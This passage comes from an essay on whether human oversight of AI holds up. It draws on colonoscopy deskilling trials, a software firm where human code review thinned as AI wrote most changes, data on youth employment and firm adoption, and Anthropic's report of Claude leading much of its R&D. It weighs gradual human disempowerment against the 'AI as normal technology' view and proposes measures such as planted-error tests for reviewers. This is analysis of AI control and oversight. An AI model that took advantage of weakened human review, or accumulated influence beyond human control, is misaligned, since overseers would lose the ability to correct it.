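Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 41 such policies and found that people generally could not do what the policies expected of them. Green also argued that the policies made matters worse, because officials could adopt a flawed algorithm, point to the human reviewer as protection, and avoid blame for the harm. He was writing before today's AI agents existed, and newer systems may give better explanations of their outputs. But his objection that these policies create a false sense of security still applies wherever nobody has checked which errors the reviewer catches.

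Medicine provides some direct evidence on whether people keep the skill they would need to overrule a machine. During a colonoscopy, software can highlight possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. Many randomised trials show that doctors find more growths with this help, according to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues examined what happens without it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, they compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. Some took place in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and the rest in the three months after.

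The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the earlier procedures and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. The fall of 6 percentage points had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The study did not assign doctors at random, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the difference.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

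| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that these doctors had neither gained nor lost skill after they stopped using it. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed. They are consistent with a modest loss, though probably not one as large as the Polish estimate. But the AI had not helped these doctors much, so they may never have come to rely on it, and three of the six used it for only about 100 procedures each. The two studies leave open whether using AI for a few months erodes skill, and neither can show what happens to doctors who have worked with it for ten years or who trained with it from the start.

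Software companies have moved much further. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The measure was the number of completed pull requests, which are proposed software changes that a colleague normally checks. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026, and compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI.

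By April 2026, output per person had nearly doubled, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of the changes as written by AI. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes, and automated reviewers covered more of them than people did. When people reviewed a change, they increasingly approved it without comment. The company had set a target for output and hadn't decided to reduce human oversight, but people had less time to look at each change.

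Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and so did the number of fixes. The code may have been good enough not to need close review, or reviewers may have missed faults that nobody has found yet. These figures can't distinguish the two explanations. They also come from one company that had unlimited access to AI tools and was enthusiastic about using them. Elsewhere, people sometimes review AI's work more closely. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. It also cites a finding that many AI-written changes get no review at all.

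Careful review becomes harder to justify as AI improves. Suppose an AI system makes one serious mistake in 1,000 cases, and a person who spends ten minutes checking each case catches half the mistakes. She will need about 333 hours for each mistake she catches, which costs nearly $17,000 at $50 an hour. Her employer saves money by dropping the review unless a typical mistake costs more than that. If the error rate falls tenfold, the cost per mistake caught rises to about $170,000. A law can require the employer to keep her, but it would also have to make it worthwhile for the employer to pay for careful checking.

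### How far displacement has gone

The clearest sign of displacement so far is among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University reported in *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. They did not find similar displacement across the workforce as a whole.

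Economists disagree about the cause. American interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. Either could have hurt new graduates in these jobs. In the first version of their study, in 2025, the Stanford economists compared workers within the same firm, so a shock that hit all of a firm's workers equally could not explain the gap. But a firm short of money might still cut junior office jobs first. The Yale Budget Lab looked at the whole American labour market in 2025 and found no discernible disruption since ChatGPT's release. Both findings can be true, because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce.

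Most American firms have been slow to adopt AI. The share using it rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to answers to a Census Bureau question reported by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok in August 2026. At that pace, it would take nearly five more years for half of firms to be using it. A firm that uses AI a little counts the same as one that has reorganised around it, so the adoption rate is a poor measure of how much work people have handed over to AI.

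AI companies are moving much faster. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so the figure needs outside confirmation. METR's staff found no use for any of the evaluations that AI models designed for them, which is another reason for caution. But even if the true figure were half as high, it would be a large transfer of work in six months, in the field that shapes every later AI system.

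### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to spread only as fast as organisations can change, however quickly the models improve, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. Factory owners, for example, gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had redesigned the building and retrained the workers.

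They also expect people to stay in charge and to spend a growing part of their work controlling AI. People can do this without approving every decision. Companies can audit and monitor AI systems, restrict what they are allowed to do and install automatic cut-offs, much as engineers do with other powerful machines. A business that deploys AI it can't control will suffer expensive failures, so competition may reward caution more often than Kulveit and colleagues assume.

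They later narrowed the disagreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with forecasters who expect much faster change. Both sides agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if systems that can do nearly everything people do arrived and spread soon. They also agreed that AI should not yet make important decisions or control critical systems. They therefore disagree largely about when AI that capable might arrive and how fast organisations would come to rely on it.

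The history of employment supports the optimists. David Autor and colleagues found in *New Frontiers* (2022) that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 did kinds of work that did not exist in 1940. Nobody in 1940 could have listed those jobs, so our failure to name the jobs of 2060 is weak evidence that no new ones will appear. This history is a limited guide, however, because earlier machines could not also learn the new jobs.

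Some economists reply that people would still have work even if AI were better at everything, as Noah Smith argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). Suppose an hour of AI time can produce $100 worth of drug research, or do bookkeeping that would take a person five hours. A firm would rather pay a bookkeeper up to $20 an hour than take the AI off drug research. Her job is safe as long as AI time is scarce. If new data centres bring the price of AI time down to $5 an hour, nobody will pay her more than $1 an hour. Whether people keep well-paid work could then depend on how quickly companies can build chips and power stations, or on laws that reserve some computing power or some jobs.

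Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about most of the economy for the next few years, and the census figures fit their account well. The software company is harder to reconcile with their account, because human scrutiny there declined within months despite strong reasons to care about faulty code, and the expensive failures that should have restored scrutiny had not appeared by April 2026. Anthropic's figures also suggest that AI's slow spread through ordinary firms may be a poor guide to its spread through AI research.

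### Observations that would favour each side

The two accounts predict different things, and people could check many of them within a few years.

| What to watch | Would favour gradual disempowerment | Would favour normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Young workers in exposed jobs | The gap spreads to older workers and other jobs | The gap closes as they move into new kinds of work |
| Labour's share of income | It falls year after year while output grows quickly | It stays near 60 per cent |
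| Human review | Firms keep reducing it and face no penalty | Costly failures lead firms to restore it |
| Government | Spending on people falls as wage taxes matter less | Voters get what they ask for as often as before |
| Working without AI | Staff can no longer do the job | Staff take over with some delay |

The table omits wages because they are a poor early signal. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which pay rises for years as AI makes people more productive, then collapses before automation is complete. Rising pay would therefore not refute their hypothesis. This is a weakness, since a theory that fits both rising and falling wages is hard to test, and it makes the other rows more important.

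### Shared ownership and measures of influence

If most income is going to flow to capital, an obvious remedy is to give everyone some capital. Alaska has done this on a small scale since 1982, when its Permanent Fund, built from oil revenue, began paying residents a yearly dividend. A similar fund holding shares in AI companies could keep people comfortable after they stopped earning wages.

It would do less for their influence. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the dividend roughly in half because the state was short of money, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Residents could vote against him but had no other way to influence the fund. Giving each person voting shares directly would give them more secure influence, because a government would have to seize property to take the shares away. People in need of money might sell their shares, though, as many Russians did with their privatisation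 vouchers in the 1990s. A ban on selling would prevent that, but millions of small shareholders seldom control a company, and AI systems might end up casting their votes for them.

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest taxing AI revenue, limiting what AI may own, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a limit costs, the harder companies will work to get around it, and a country that accepts the cost alone may fall behind others. They write that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

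Measurement is cheaper and could start now. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and the amount it spends without supervision. California will soon collect related data. From January 2027, SB 951 will require employers to disclose when AI or other automation is a substantial cause of a mass layoff, and the state will publish summaries, according to the National Law Review. These notices will not cover firms that stop hiring graduates without laying anyone off, which may be how much of the gap among young workers arose.

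The software company's count of completed changes showed the gain in output but not that people had stopped reading the code. A regulator could measure review directly by planting known errors and counting how many each reviewer catches. Airports already test screeners this way by inserting images of fake weapons into their X-ray pictures. If a reviewer caught 60 of 100 planted errors, her true detection rate would probably lie between 50 and 70 per cent. Article 14 could then require reviewers to meet a minimum detection rate, instead of requiring only that they be able to object.

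Organisations could also practise working without AI, as the doctors in Norway did for the last part of their trial. A hospital or tax office that switched off its AI systems for a week each year would learn whether its staff could still do the work. The people it serves would be worse off that week, since claims would take longer and inexperienced doctors might miss growths that the software would have shown them. This harm will grow as AI improves, which will make organisations more tempted to cancel the exercise.
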